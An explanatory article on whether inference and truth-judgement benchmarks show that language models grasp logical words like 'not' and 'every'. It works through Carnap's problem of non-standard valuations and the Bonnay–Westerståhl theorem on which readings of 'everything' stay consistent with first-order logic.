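# Do behavioural tests show that an AI model understands logical words such as "not" and "every"?

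## What is being tested when a model is asked to reason with "not" and "every"?

Logical words such as "not", "or" and "every" appear in reasoning on any subject. Researchers have therefore built many tests of how well language models (programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting how it continues) handle these words. Most are behavioural tests, in which researchers examine only the model's answers, not the computation behind them. In the most common format, the tester gives the model some premises and asks what follows from them. A simple example is "Every guest signed. Ana did not sign. Was Ana a guest?"

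The right answer is no, because a guest would have signed. Such items appeal to testers because answering them doesn't require knowing who Ana is or what the guests were signing. In *LogicSkills*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) for formal reasoning, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) describe logical problems as proxies for deductive competence, where success should reflect sensitivity to logical structure and not surface cues or knowledge of the world. To keep such knowledge out, they use nonsense words in the style of Lewis Carroll in half of the problems that test what follows from what. From "All raths are uffish" and "Zindle is a rath", a model has to conclude that Zindle is uffish.

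Whether a high score on such items shows that a model understands "every" and "not" depends on what the two words mean and on what "understands" means.

### Logical constants and their textbook meanings

The argument about Ana remains good if other words of the same kind replace "guest", "signed" and "Ana". It fails if "some" replaces "every", because Ana could then be a guest who did not sign. Logicians call "every" and "not" logical constants, which are words or symbols whose meaning does not depend on the subject under discussion. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle's rough criterion for such topic-neutral words, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constants* (2005), is that a foreigner who understood only these words in an English paragraph would get no clue to what the paragraph was about. The criterion is too vague for hard cases, and philosophers still argue over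 the identity sign, tense and "there are infinitely many", but they broadly agree that "not", "or" and "every" are logical constants.

Textbooks give the meaning of a logical constant by stating how it affects the truth of the sentences that contain it. The basic notion is a valuation, which assigns true or false to every sentence of a language. Two small tables are enough to give the meanings of "not" and "or", where A and B stand for any sentences.

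| A | not A |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| false | true |

| A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | true |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | false |

The logician's "or" is thus inclusive: "Ana signed or Ben signed" is true if both did.

The definition of a valuation does not require it to match these tables. An assignment that marks both "Ana signed" and "Ana did not sign" as true is still a valuation. Matching the table for "not" is an extra condition, which Bonnay and Westerståhl (2016), in *Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem*, write as v(¬A) = 1 if and only if v(A) = 0. Here v is the valuation, ¬ means "not", and 1 and 0 stand for true and false.

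A table of this kind does not work for "every", because the truth of "Every guest signed" depends on people and what they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives the usual treatment, which starts from a domain, the set of things that the sentences are about. An interpretation then matches each name with one member of the domain and each predicate, such as "guest", with a set of members. A sentence of the form "for every x, … x …" is true if "… x …" is true whichever member of the domain x stands for. "Every guest signed" becomes "for every x, if x was a guest, then x signed".

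If the domain is Ana, Ben and Cleo, and only Ben and Cleo were guests and only they signed, then "every guest signed" is true. The condition "if x was a guest, then x signed" holds for Ben and Cleo. It also holds for Ana, who was not a guest, because in logic "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If Ana had been a guest and had not signed, the sentence would be false, however many others had signed. "Every guest signed" is therefore true when the set of guests is contained in the set of signers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* describes "all" as signifying the relation of inclusion between two sets.

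The standard interpretation gives these words their textbook meanings. "Not" reverses a sentence's truth value, "or" follows its truth table, and "every" ranges over the whole domain. Carnap called this interpretation "normal".

The English words fit these definitions only roughly. A speaker who says "Every guest signed" means the guests at a particular party, and the listener restricts the domain to them. If the party had no guests, the textbook clause makes the sentence true because no guest failed to sign, but many English speakers would resist calling it true. Negation in English fits its definition even less closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) treats it as opposition in meaning, which takes several forms. Tessler and Franke (2020) describe two, following Aristotle. Contradictory opposites must differ in truth value, as "No humans are rational" and "Some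 humans are rational" do. Contrary opposites cannot both be true but can both be false, as with "All humans are rational" and "No humans are rational". On this analysis, "not happy" is the contradictory of "happy", while "unhappy" is a contrary, because a person can be neither happy nor unhappy. Yet people often say "not happy" when they mean "unhappy", so a model that reads the phrase that way departs from the truth table but follows common English usage.

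Philosophers disagree about how formal languages relate to natural ones. Some hold that a formula shows the underlying form of an English sentence, some that it is a cleaned-up replacement for the sentence, and others that it is a simplified model of English. A tester can mostly avoid this dispute by stating which things "every" covers and by using "not" in sentences where a contrary reading is unlikely. Otherwise, an answer marked wrong may show only that the model followed ordinary usage.

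### What follows from what

An argument is valid if no interpretation makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. The argument about Ana is valid. If both premises were true and the conclusion, "Ana was not a guest", were false, then "Ana was a guest" would be true by the table for "not", so Ana would be in the set of guests. That set lies inside the set of signers by the clause for "every", so Ana would have signed. But then the premise "Ana did not sign" would be false, which contradicts the assumption that both premises were true.

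The consequence relation is the complete list of which conclusions follow from which sets of premises. For example, "Ana was not a guest" follows from "Every guest signed" and "Ana did not sign", and "Ana signed or Ben signed" follows from "Ana signed". The reverse of the second inference is not on the list, since Ben alone may have signed. The list is infinite, so a benchmark can only sample it. It is still useful to imagine a model that accepts every argument on the list and no others, since no inference benchmark could require more.

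Logicians call a valuation or interpretation consistent with the consequence relation if it never makes the premises of a valid argument true and its conclusion false. The standard interpretation is consistent in this sense because the list of valid arguments was drawn up using the standard meanings of the words. A non-standard interpretation is any other interpretation that is consistent with the same list. This definition leaves open whether any exist.

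### Three kinds of behavioural test

The item about Ana belongs to an inference test, in which the model has to say only whether a conclusion follows from given premises. Many inference tests use three labels. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) defines "True" as meaning that the premises entail the hypothesis, "False" that they entail its negation, and "Unknown" that they entail neither. The names are a little misleading, because all three labels describe how the hypothesis relates to the premises, not whether it is actually true. The hypothesis "Ana was a guest" is labelled "False" because "Ana was not a guest" follows from the premises, and a model can give that label without any information about who was actually at the party.

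Recent models do well on this format. In *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark restricted to one-place predicates such as "is a guest", most of the models tested score above 98 per cent on items whose correct label is "True". Items whose correct label is "False" are harder, and GPT-5.4 in its High setting still labels 5.7 per cent of them "Unknown".

In a truth-judgement test, the model judges whether a sentence is true of a given scene, table or set of facts. The method comes from the study of child language. Gordon's *The Truth-Value Judgment Task* describes its core as a two-way judgement on whether a statement accurately describes a situation. In one version, a child watches a scene, hears Kermit the Frog describe it, and feeds him a cookie if he was right or a rag if he was wrong. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, adapted the idea for models that accept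 both pictures and text. A typical written item is a description of 20 blocks on a table, 12 red and 8 blue, followed by the question "Are all of the blocks on the table red?" The correct answer is no, but it would be yes if "some" replaced "all". Parallel items replace the description with a picture. The difference matters because a model could treat the written item as another inference problem, with the description as its premises.

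A wrong answer in such a test can have more than one explanation. Gordon discusses a picture of three farmers, each feeding a donkey, with a fourth donkey that nobody feeds. Asked "Is every farmer feeding a donkey?", children typically say no and point to the unfed donkey, although the answer is yes by the textbook clause. One explanation is that the children think "every" requires farmers and donkeys to be paired one-to-one, with none left over. Another is that they know the word but assume the extra donkey must be there for a reason. Stephen Crain and colleagues retold the problem as a story in which every skier drinks a cup of cider and some cups remain on the table, and children who had answered the donkey question wrongly now gave the adult answer. That favours the second explanation, but the two set-ups differed in several ways, and Gordon declines to say which difference changed the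 children's answers.

A third kind of test asks the model to produce an answer under negation, rather than check a conclusion or judge a sentence. If the prompt is "Name an animal that is not a mammal", "trout" is correct, "dog" fails because it is a mammal, and "granite" fails because it is not an animal. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of questions that differ only in a negative expression, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". It measures how often a model that answered the plain question correctly changes its answer under negation, and how often the new answer stays within the category. Across eight models, the average rate of repeating the original answer ranged from 37 to 71 per cent. These figures should not be compared directly with the 98 per cent, because the questions are odd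 and most of the models are not those in *QMFOL*. They do suggest that skill with "not" in one format may not carry over to another.

### Looking at the computation

Besides testing a model's behaviour, researchers can inspect and alter what happens inside it. A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between token positions, and other units, called MLP neurons, rework the numbers at each position separately. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The model uses the activations at the final position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, selects a token, adds it to the text and begins again. Researchers intervene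 on an activation by overwriting some of these numbers midway and letting the rest of the computation run as usual. If the output changes, the altered numbers had a causal influence on it.

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from a run of the same model on another input. Yoon and colleagues do this with the two questions about Spain and check how far the patch moves the model's preference between "Madrid" and an alternative such as "Paris". They measure preference by the log-probability gap, which is the log-probability of "Paris" minus the log-probability of "Madrid". Suppose, with invented figures, that the gap is −6 on the plain question and +2 on the negated one, and that patching from the plain run into the negated run lowers it to −2. The patch has then moved the gap by 4, half the difference between the two runs. A patch elsewhere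 in the network might hardly move it. By repeating the procedure across layers and positions, researchers can trace where in the network "not" affects the answer.

### Two things "understands" may mean

Understanding "every" can mean reasoning correctly with it, which involves accepting the arguments on the list and rejecting the others. It can also mean using the word with its standard truth conditions, so that "Every guest signed" is taken to be true exactly when no guest failed to sign. People who have one of these abilities usually have the other, and everyday talk of understanding does not distinguish them.

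Bonnay and Westerståhl assume that competence in a language includes mastery of truth conditions. They ask whether a learner could work out what the logical constants mean if the learner's only evidence were how these words behave in inferences. An evaluator who has only a model's inference scores is in a similar position.

*LogicSkills* tested models both on judging which conclusions follow and on building countermodels, small situations in which the premises of an invalid argument are true and its conclusion false. One such argument runs from "every F is G" and "a is G" to "a is F". A possible countermodel has two objects, 0 and 1, where F applies only to 0, G applies to both, and "a" names 1. Finding it requires keeping track of when "every F is G" is true. GPT-4o scored 86.3 per cent on judging what follows but 10.0 per cent on countermodels, which shows that a model can be good at judging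 arguments and poor at describing situations in which their premises are true. Across all the models, most of the failed countermodels were well-formed but did not refute the argument, typically because a premise came out false. OpenAI's o3, a model trained for extended reasoning, scored almost 99 per cent on both tasks, so not all language models have this gap. A low countermodel score also doesn't prove that a model has the wrong truth conditions, because the task requires searching through possible situations as well.

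The question is whether correct reasoning with "not" and "every" shows that a model uses these words with their standard truth conditions. Inferentialists hold that the rules for reasoning with a logical word fix its meaning, so they have reason to answer yes. A result published by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in 1943 poses a difficulty for that answer. He showed that even the complete consequence relation of classical logic is consistent with more than one interpretation of its logical constants.

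## Can a model get every inference right and still not mean "not"?

In *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), Carnap let logicians choose their rules of inference freely and said that this choice alone would determine what the logical symbols meant. In *Formalization of logic* (1943), he set a stricter standard. According to Brîncuş, in *Non-categoricitatea logicii (I). Problema unei formalizări complete*, a system of rules fully formalizes logic by this standard if it meets three conditions: it proves every logical truth, it derives every valid argument, and the logical constants keep their standard meanings in every interpretation consistent with the rules. The usual systems meet the first two conditions but fail the third. The mathematicians B. A. Bernstein and E. V. Huntington had already studied this failure in algebraic terms in 1932 and 1933.

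The failure is easiest to see in propositional logic, which covers "not", "and", "or" and "if" but not the inner structure of the sentences they apply to. (Carnap found a similar failure for "every".) Let p and q stand for simple sentences such as "Ana signed" and "Ben signed", and let A and B stand for any sentences.

### Where inference is enough

For one word, the inferences do fix the meaning. Three valid arguments govern "and":

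- from A and B as separate premises to "A and B"
- from "A and B" to A
- from "A and B" to B

A valuation is consistent with the consequence relation if it never makes the premises of a valid argument true and the conclusion false. On any such valuation, "A and B" must be true when A and B are both true, because it follows from them. A and B must also both be true when "A and B" is true, because each follows from it. So "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true, which is the textbook truth table. In *Rules, Logic, and Meaning*, del Valle-Inclán uses this case to show what inferentialists hope to find for every logical constant.

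The same method settles only three of the four rows in the truth table for "or". "A or B" follows from A and also from B, so it must be true whenever either of them is true. In the fourth row, A and B are both false, and so is "A or B". An inference from "A or B" to A, or from "A or B" to B, would guarantee this row, but neither inference is valid.

Valid inferences leave a similar gap for "not". In classical logic, every sentence follows from A together with "not A", so if at least one sentence is false, A and "not A" cannot both be true. But no valid argument rules out both being false. "A or not A" has to be true, because it follows from any premises, but that doesn't force either half to be true unless "or" already obeys the fourth row of its truth table, where two false halves make a false sentence.

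In *Carnap's Problem*, Koslow (2010) sets out these partial results. He obtains a two-way condition for "and", but only one-way conditions for "not", "or" and "if". To get the other direction for these three words, he notes, a logician has to add a requirement beyond the one that valid arguments preserve truth.

### Valuations that break the truth tables

The simplest non-standard valuation makes every sentence true. It is consistent with the consequence relation because it makes no valid argument's conclusion false. But it makes both p and "not p" true, which violates the truth table for "not".

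Koslow concedes that this example looks like a "cheap shot", but he thinks simply excluding it would be arbitrary. Many writers exclude it by assuming that at least one sentence is false. Del Valle-Inclán observes that they rarely justify this assumption. Bonnay and Westerståhl also make it, because they consider it so weak that it hardly needs defending. A speaker who called every sentence true would be easy to detect by asking whether a few sentences are true, but inference tests don't include such questions.

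The second kind of non-standard valuation makes some sentences false, so this assumption does not rule it out. A tautology is a sentence that every standard valuation makes true, such as "p or not p". The second kind of valuation makes all tautologies true and everything else false. It is consistent with the consequence relation. If the premises of a valid argument are true under it, they are tautologies, so every standard valuation makes them true. Because the argument is valid, every standard valuation also makes the conclusion true, so the conclusion is a tautology and is true under this valuation too. Yet the valuation makes "p or not p" true while making both p and "not p" false, since neither is a tautology.

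A smaller example with two standard valuations shows the mechanism better. In the first, only Ana signed, so p is true and q is false. In the second, only Ben signed, so p is false and q is true. A combined valuation makes a sentence true when both standard valuations make it true, and false otherwise.

| Sentence | Only Ana signed | Only Ben signed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | false | false |
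| q | false | true | false |
| not p | false | true | false |
| not q | true | false | false |
| p or q | true | true | true |
| p or p | true | false | false |
| p and q | false | false | false |
| not (p and q) | true | true | true |

In the last column, the combined one, "p or q" is true while p, q and "not p" are all false. Even so, no valid argument has true premises and a false conclusion there. If the premises of a valid argument are true in the combined column, they are true in both of the other columns. Those columns are standard valuations, so the conclusion is true in both, and therefore in the combined column too. The combined column does make "p or q" true and p false, but the argument from "p or q" to p is invalid, so this is not a counterexample.

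No truth table of any kind, familiar or strange, describes "or" in that last column. "p or q" and "p or p" each join two false sentences, yet the first is true and the second false. "Not" is equally irregular: p and "p and q" are both false, but the negation of p is false and the negation of "p and q" is true. (One proposed remedy exploits this irregularity by demanding compositionality.)

Koslow discusses an equivalent example from D. J. Shoesmith and Timothy Smiley. It replaces true and false with four values, for sentences true in both of the standard columns, in the first only, in the second only, and in neither. Only the value for "true in both" counts as true. Koslow rejects the objection that the example depends on introducing several kinds of falsehood. The four values are only one way to construct the example, and the result still assigns each sentence either true or false, which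 is all that the definition of a valuation requires.

### The general fact

In all these cases, the valuation corresponds to a deductively closed theory, which is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. The valuations consistent with the consequence relation are exactly those that correspond to such theories.

To prove this, take any valuation and let T be the set of sentences it makes true. The valuation conflicts with the consequence relation if and only if some valid argument has all its premises in T and its conclusion outside T, which means that T is not deductively closed. So the valuation is consistent with the consequence relation if and only if T is deductively closed.

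A valuation that is consistent with the consequence relation is standard if and only if its theory is free of contradiction and complete. A theory is free of contradiction if it never contains both a sentence and its negation. Logicians call such a theory "consistent", but that is a different use of the word from the one above. A theory is complete if, for every sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation.

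If a valuation is standard, the table for "not" makes exactly one of A and "not A" true, so the theory contains exactly one of them. Conversely, suppose a deductively closed theory T contains exactly one of A and "not A", for every A. Then "not" obeys its table, and the three arguments given earlier show that "and" does too. If T contains A or contains B, it contains "A or B" by closure. If it contains neither, it contains "not A" and "not B", so by closure it also contains "not (A or B)" and therefore lacks "A or B", as the fourth row requires. "If" works in the same way, because "if A then B" follows from "not A" alone and from B alone, while its negation follows from A together with "not B".

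It follows that there are only two ways to be non-standard, as Carnap found. Either the theory contains some sentence and its negation, and therefore every sentence, or it leaves out both a sentence and its negation. In the second case "or" fails as well, because "A or not A" is true while both halves are false. Bonnay and Westerståhl add that in every valuation of the second kind, "and" is standard but "not", "or", "if" and "if and only if" are not.

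According to Brîncuș's *Carnap's Writings on Semantics*, Carnap traced the problem to the usual rules, which can express only that one sentence follows from others or that a sentence is a theorem. They cannot state that two sentences cannot both be true, or that two sentences cannot both be false. The first omission allows the valuation that makes every sentence true, and the second allows valuations that make a sentence and its negation both false. Carnap's remedy was to add rules that can state both restrictions, including some rules with several conclusions.

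Non-standard valuations greatly outnumber standard ones. The construction with Ana and Ben works for any set of standard valuations, and it produces every valuation consistent with the consequence relation. To see why, suppose a sentence A is not in a deductively closed theory T. Then A does not follow from T, so some standard valuation makes everything in T true and A false. T therefore contains exactly the sentences true on every standard valuation that makes everything in T true.

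If p and q are the only simple sentences, there are four standard valuations and sixteen possible sets of them, each of which gives a different valuation. The four sets with a single member give the standard valuations themselves. The empty set gives the all-true valuation, because it contains no valuation in which a sentence could be false. The other eleven sets give valuations of the second kind, and the set of all four gives the one that makes only tautologies true. With three simple sentences, the total rises to 256, of which eight are standard.

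### Why soundness and completeness theorems do not help

The usual proof systems for propositional logic are sound, meaning they derive only valid arguments, and complete, meaning they derive all of them. Together, the soundness and completeness theorems establish that the arguments the system derives are the same as the valid ones, but not that this match ties the symbols to their truth tables.

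Non-standard valuations leave the second list unchanged. Suppose a logician who has counted only standard valuations as possible interpretations now admits the combined valuation too. The combined valuation is not a counterexample to any valid argument, so none drops off the list. Each invalid argument still has its standard counterexample, so none is added. The proof system is therefore as sound and complete for the enlarged range of interpretations as it was for the original one.

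The logician could even do without the standard valuations. Koslow gives a completeness proof, which he credits to Lindenbaum and Scott, that assumes nothing about how valuations treat the connectives. When a conclusion does not follow from certain premises, the proof uses the valuation that makes true exactly the sentences that do follow from them. This valuation makes the premises true and the conclusion false, and it is consistent with the consequence relation because the set of sentences it makes true is deductively closed. Every invalid argument therefore has a counterexample.

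If the language has an unlimited supply of simple sentences and the argument has finitely many premises, that counterexample is never standard. Some simple sentence does not occur in the premises, so neither it nor its negation follows from them, and the counterexample makes both false. For arguments with finitely many premises, which are the only ones a tester can write down, the proof system is therefore sound and complete for a range of interpretations that includes no standard valuation.

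Alonzo Church, however, saw no deficiency in the formalization when he reviewed Carnap's book in 1944, and Koslow agrees with him. On their view, logicians can keep the usual rules and not use the non-standard interpretations. That works for someone who already knows the truth tables and is choosing an interpretation. But a tester is trying to discover from a model's answers which interpretation fits its words, and can't settle that by choosing one.

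### One standard connective repairs the others

The connectives' departures from their truth tables are linked, so they are easier to correct than the number of valuations suggests. Suppose a valuation is consistent with the consequence relation, makes at least one sentence false, and obeys the truth table for "or". "A or not A" is a tautology, so it is true, and by the table for "or" at least one of A and "not A" is true. They cannot both be true, because then every sentence would follow and none would be false. So exactly one of them is true, for every A. The set of true sentences is therefore consistent and complete, and all the connectives obey their standard truth tables.

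Other connectives can also fix the meaning of "not". For example, every sentence follows from "A if and only if not A", so if any sentence is false, this one is too. Provided "if and only if" obeys its truth table, A and "not A" then differ in truth value.

The exception is the all-true valuation. It satisfies the tables for "or", "if" and "if and only if", because each makes the whole true when both parts are true, but it violates the table for "not". So anyone who assumes that "or" is standard must also assume that something is false. Assuming that "not" is standard already guarantees this, because either p or "not p" must then be false.

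Bonnay and Westerståhl take the observation about a single connective from the philosopher James Garson, but they object to it as a solution because it doesn't explain why a learner would already know the standard meaning of one connective. The observation could still help a tester. If some other kind of evidence established that a model uses "or" with its standard truth table and treats at least one sentence as false, the model's inferences would determine the meanings of the remaining connectives.

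### What a perfect score would establish

The model imagined earlier accepts every valid argument and rejects all others. We will assume that its words have some interpretation on which the arguments it accepts preserve truth, because without that assumption we could infer nothing about truth conditions from its answers.

The tester can infer from the acceptances that the interpretation is consistent with the consequence relation. By the general fact, every deductively closed theory meets that condition. Correctly rejecting an argument only requires recognizing that its premises could be true and its conclusion false. For the step from "Ana signed or Ben signed" to "Ana signed", this happens on both the combined valuation and the standard valuation on which only Ben signed, so rejecting the step does not show which of them the model's use of "or" allows for.

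The three-way format doesn't add anything either, since its labels concern only what follows from the premises. If the only premise is "Ana signed or Ben signed", the correct label for both "Ana signed" and "Ana did not sign" is "Unknown". A speaker with the standard "not" and one whose "not" behaves as in the combined column would both give these labels. Longer arguments and nonsense vocabulary make a benchmark harder to pass by other means, but they use the same list of valid arguments and leave the same interpretations open.

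A perfect score would still fix the whole truth table for "and" and three of the four rows for "or". It would also show that, unless every sentence is true, a sentence and its negation are never true together. It would leave open whether at least one of the two must be true.

### A reasoner who accepts only what is certain

Valuations of the second kind match the beliefs of any careful person who doesn't know everything, even though they may look like artefacts.

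Suppose a host finds exactly one signature in the guest book. It is too smudged to read, but the host knows it is either Ana's or Ben's. The host reasons perfectly and accepts a sentence only when certain of it. The host accepts "Ana signed or Ben signed" and accepts that they did not both sign, but does not accept "Ana signed", "Ben signed" or the negation of either. This pattern matches the last column of the table above, with "accepted" in place of "true".

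The match does not depend on the details of the story. Any reasoner of this sort accepts whatever is true on all the standard valuations it cannot rule out, and every valuation consistent with the consequence relation can be generated in this way. If only one standard valuation is left, the reasoner has a firm view on every question, and the pattern of acceptance is standard. If none is left, the reasoner's beliefs contradict each other and it accepts everything. If more than one is left, as happens whenever an ideal reasoner is uncertain about even a single sentence, the pattern is of the second kind.

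The pattern also appears in the correct answers to a three-way inference test. For any given premises, the hypotheses that a perfect model would label "True" are the sentences that follow from those premises, so they form a deductively closed theory. Unless the premises settle every question that the language can express, some hypothesis and its negation will both be missing from that theory. A model could not do well on the test without showing this pattern.

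The pattern shows that the host means something non-standard by "not" only if the host considers false every sentence that the host does not accept. *A Paradox of Rejection* distinguishes not accepting something from denying it. To deny something is to answer "no" to a question, which is incompatible with suspending judgement on it. Asked whether Ana signed, the host would reply "I don't know", because the host thinks that "Ana signed" is either true or false but lacks the evidence to say which. On this account, the host uses "not" with its standard truth table, and the gaps in what the host accepts come from ignorance.

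The pattern of acceptance does not establish that reading, though it is a natural one. A second speaker might hold that a sentence is true only if something settles it. Some philosophers take this view of vague words. If Tom is a borderline case, they may count "Tom is tall or Tom is not tall" as true, because it is true wherever one draws the line for "tall", but count neither half as true. The technique behind this view, supervaluation, comes from Bas van Fraassen. *Supervaluationism and Paraconsistency* notes that it keeps classical logical truths and entailments but departs from the classical treatment of truth in other respects.

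This speaker might think it is settled that exactly one of Ana and Ben signed, but not settled which one. The speaker would then accept the same sentences as the host and draw the same conclusions from them. But for the speaker, neither "Ana signed" nor "Ana did not sign" would be true, while for the host one of them is already true.

A tester also could not tell the two speakers apart by giving them new evidence. If they were told that the signature is Ana's, both would accept "Ana signed" and "Ben did not sign", because these follow from the new information and what they accepted before. The tester would have to ask what they deny as well as what they accept, or find out how they judge "Ana signed" when the facts about the signature are fixed but unknown to them.

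## Can a model reason correctly with "every" and leave some things out?

Even if other evidence shows that a model's "not", "and", "or" and "if" obey their truth tables, its inferences don't determine what it means by "every". The model could accept all valid arguments and reject all invalid ones, yet use "every" in a way that always leaves some objects out.

### "Everything" as a set of sets

To find out which meanings stay open, Bonnay and Westerståhl start with a range of possible meanings from formal semantics, where a word such as "everything" or "something" stands for a set of subsets of the domain. "Everything is F" is true if the set of things that are F belongs to the set that "everything" stands for. On its standard meaning, "everything" stands for the set that contains only the whole domain. The standard set for "something" contains every subset except the empty one, and the set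 for "at least two things" contains every subset with two or more objects.

Any set of subsets of the domain, other than the standard one, is a candidate for a non-standard "everything". Five objects have 32 subsets, which can form 2³², or about 4.3 billion, sets of subsets. Nearly all of the candidates conflict with some valid argument.

### Which candidates survive

First-order logic is the standard logic of "every" and "some". According to Bonnay and Westerståhl's theorem, a candidate is consistent with its consequence relation exactly when it means "every A", for some set A that meets three conditions:

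- A is a non-empty part of the domain.
- A contains every object that has a name.
- The language's function symbols never lead out of A.

A function symbol is an expression such as "the mother of", which forms a new term from an old one. If the language has this symbol and Ana is in A, then A also contains her mother, her mother's mother and so on. The theorem also assumes that a predicate may apply to any subset of the domain. Without that assumption, a similar result holds for the subsets that the language can define.

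To prove the theorem in one direction, take a candidate Q that is consistent with the consequence relation. "Everything is F or not F" is a logical truth, so the whole domain belongs to Q. Three valid arguments then restrict Q further:

- From "everything is F" and "everything is G" to "everything is F and G". If two sets belong to Q, so does their overlap.
- From "everything is F and G" to "everything is F". If a set belongs to Q, so does any larger set that includes it.
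- From "everything is F" to "not everything is non-F". The empty set therefore does not belong to Q, since otherwise every set would, including both the Fs and the non-Fs.

In a finite domain, if A is the overlap of all the sets in Q, then A is also in Q. Every set in Q includes A, and every set that includes A is in Q, so "everything is F" is true exactly when every member of A is F.

The argument needs one more step for infinite domains, where Q may have no smallest member. For example, "all but finitely many things" meets all the conditions so far. But in first-order logic we can also swap two neighbouring occurrences of "every", and this reading breaks that rule. For every natural number x, all but finitely many y are greater than x, so the sentence "for all but finitely many x, all but finitely many y are greater than x" is true. Swapping the quantifiers gives "for all but finitely many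 y, all but finitely many x are smaller than y", which is false because only finitely many natural numbers are smaller than any given y. Bonnay and Westerståhl prove that every Q without a smallest member breaks the swap rule for some relation.

A contains the named objects. Suppose F applies only to the members of A. Then "everything is F" is true, and "Ana is F" follows from it, so Ana is in A. The same reasoning with "everything's mother is F" in place of "Ana is F" shows that A contains the mothers of its members.

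For the other direction, suppose "everything" means "every A" and A meets the three conditions. Discard all the objects outside A. What remains is an ordinary interpretation with A as its domain, because every name still refers to something and no function leads outside. Every sentence keeps its truth value, since the quantifiers never ranged over the discarded objects. If a valid argument had true premises and a false conclusion under the "every A" reading, it would also have them under this ordinary interpretation, and validity rules that out. (Bonnay and Westerståhl reach the same conclusion by checking the steps of a proof system.)

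### Five people in a room

Suppose the domain is five people in a room. The language has no function symbols, and it has names for Ana, Ben and Cleo but not for the other two, a waiter and a photographer. A must contain Ana, Ben and Cleo, and may or may not contain each of the others, so "everyone" has four possible readings. For some predicates, whether "everyone" satisfies them depends on the reading. For example, suppose all five except the photographer signed, and all five except the waiter stayed late.

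| People that "everyone" covers | "Everyone signed" | "Everyone stayed late" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | true | true |
| Ana, Ben, Cleo, the waiter | true | false |
| Ana, Ben, Cleo, the photographer | false | true |
| all five | false | false |

Only the last row gives the standard reading. The meaning of "someone" changes with that of "everyone", so on the first two readings "someone did not sign" is false even though the photographer did not sign. Without any names, 31 readings would be possible, one for each non-empty set of people. Naming three people leaves four readings, and each further name halves the number.

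The reading in the top row amounts to "every named thing". Philosophers call this reading substitutional, and on it "everything is F" is true if "a is F" is true for every name a. It is the weakest of the surviving readings, because "everything is F" is easier to make true when it covers fewer objects. If the language has function symbols, the smallest A also contains every object you can get by applying those functions, repeatedly if needed, to the named objects. In arithmetic, a name for 0 and a symbol for "the next number after" are enough to reach every natural number. If the language has no names, there may be no smallest A.

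A perfect model rejects the argument from "Ana signed", "Ben signed" and "Cleo signed" to "everyone signed". This does not rule out the top row, because the set A can vary from one situation to another. The rejection shows only that the model allows for some situation in which "everyone" covers a fourth person, not that "everyone" covers the waiter and the photographer in this one. If the model's language could never have more than three names, the argument would preserve truth in every situation on the "every named thing" reading, and rejecting it would count against that reading. English has no such limit, so another situation might include a fourth named person, such as Dora.

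Bonnay and Westerståhl compare the objects outside A to the non-existent objects of free logic, which allows terms for things that do not exist. The photographer is in the domain, but "someone is a photographer" is false on the top-row reading.

### Carnap's example and Garson's

Carnap assumed an infinite domain in which every object has a name, so his own example did not depend on missing names. *Categorical Quantification* (Brîncuş, 2024) reports that he interpreted "everything is F" as "everything is F, and b is G", where b is a particular object and G is an unrelated predicate. "Everyone signed" might then mean that everyone signed and Ben is tall. Carnap traced the problem to the fact that proofs are finite. A reasoner can infer each instance from "everyone signed", but the usual rules don't allow a step from infinitely many instances back to "everyone signed".

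If Ben is tall, Carnap's interpretation gives every sentence its standard truth value, but if he is not, it makes the logical truth "everyone signed or did not sign" false. Baldwin and Brîncuş (2026), in *Categoricity for an inferential ω-logic and in L_{ω_1,ω}*, defend the case in which b is not G (here, Ben is not tall). They point out that if F is a simple predicate, no proof shows that an arbitrary object is F, so the rule for introducing "everything" never applies. This defence does not extend to complex predicates, because it is easy to prove that an arbitrary object is F or not F. Carnap's interpretation is therefore consistent with the full consequence relation only when it agrees with the standard interpretation.

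An example by James Garson fits Carnap's diagnosis better. Suppose the domain is an infinite set of guests numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A valuation can make "guest 0 signed", "guest 1 signed" and all the other instances true, but "everyone signed" false. This valuation violates no valid argument, because no finite number of instances entails "everyone signed".

This valuation is not among the readings that the theorem describes. In the example, "signed" and "is identical to itself" apply to the same guests, yet "everyone signed" is false and "everyone is identical to himself or herself" is true. A set of subsets could not produce this result, because it would make the truth of "everything is F" depend only on which objects are F. The theorem assumes this dependence.

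### Giving a name to someone left out

People who accept a rule for "every" seem to accept it for future words too. The philosopher Vann McGee observed that when someone coins a word, people keep relying on logical rules without checking whether the rules still hold. He concluded that logical rules are open-ended, meaning that they stay valid however speakers extend the language.

Murzi and Topey (2021), in *Categoricity by convention*, rule out the readings that leave something out by using open-endedness, the requirement that a rule still hold when the language is extended. Suppose "everyone" leaves out the photographer, and someone extends the language by naming him Dan. "Everyone is distinct from Dan" is now true, because "everyone" doesn't include Dan. But the ordinary rule for applying "everyone" to a named person then implies that Dan is distinct from Dan, which is false, so the rule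 fails in the extended language. If the rule is open-ended, and every object has a name in some possible extension of the language, then "everyone" leaves nobody out. From this, Murzi and Topey derive permutation invariance, the requirement to treat all objects alike, which Bonnay and Westerståhl had assumed.

Murzi and Topey need to assume only that each thing could in principle be named. McGee's argument needed a stronger assumption about which new sentences are possible, and Brîncuş found counterexamples to that assumption even in propositional logic.

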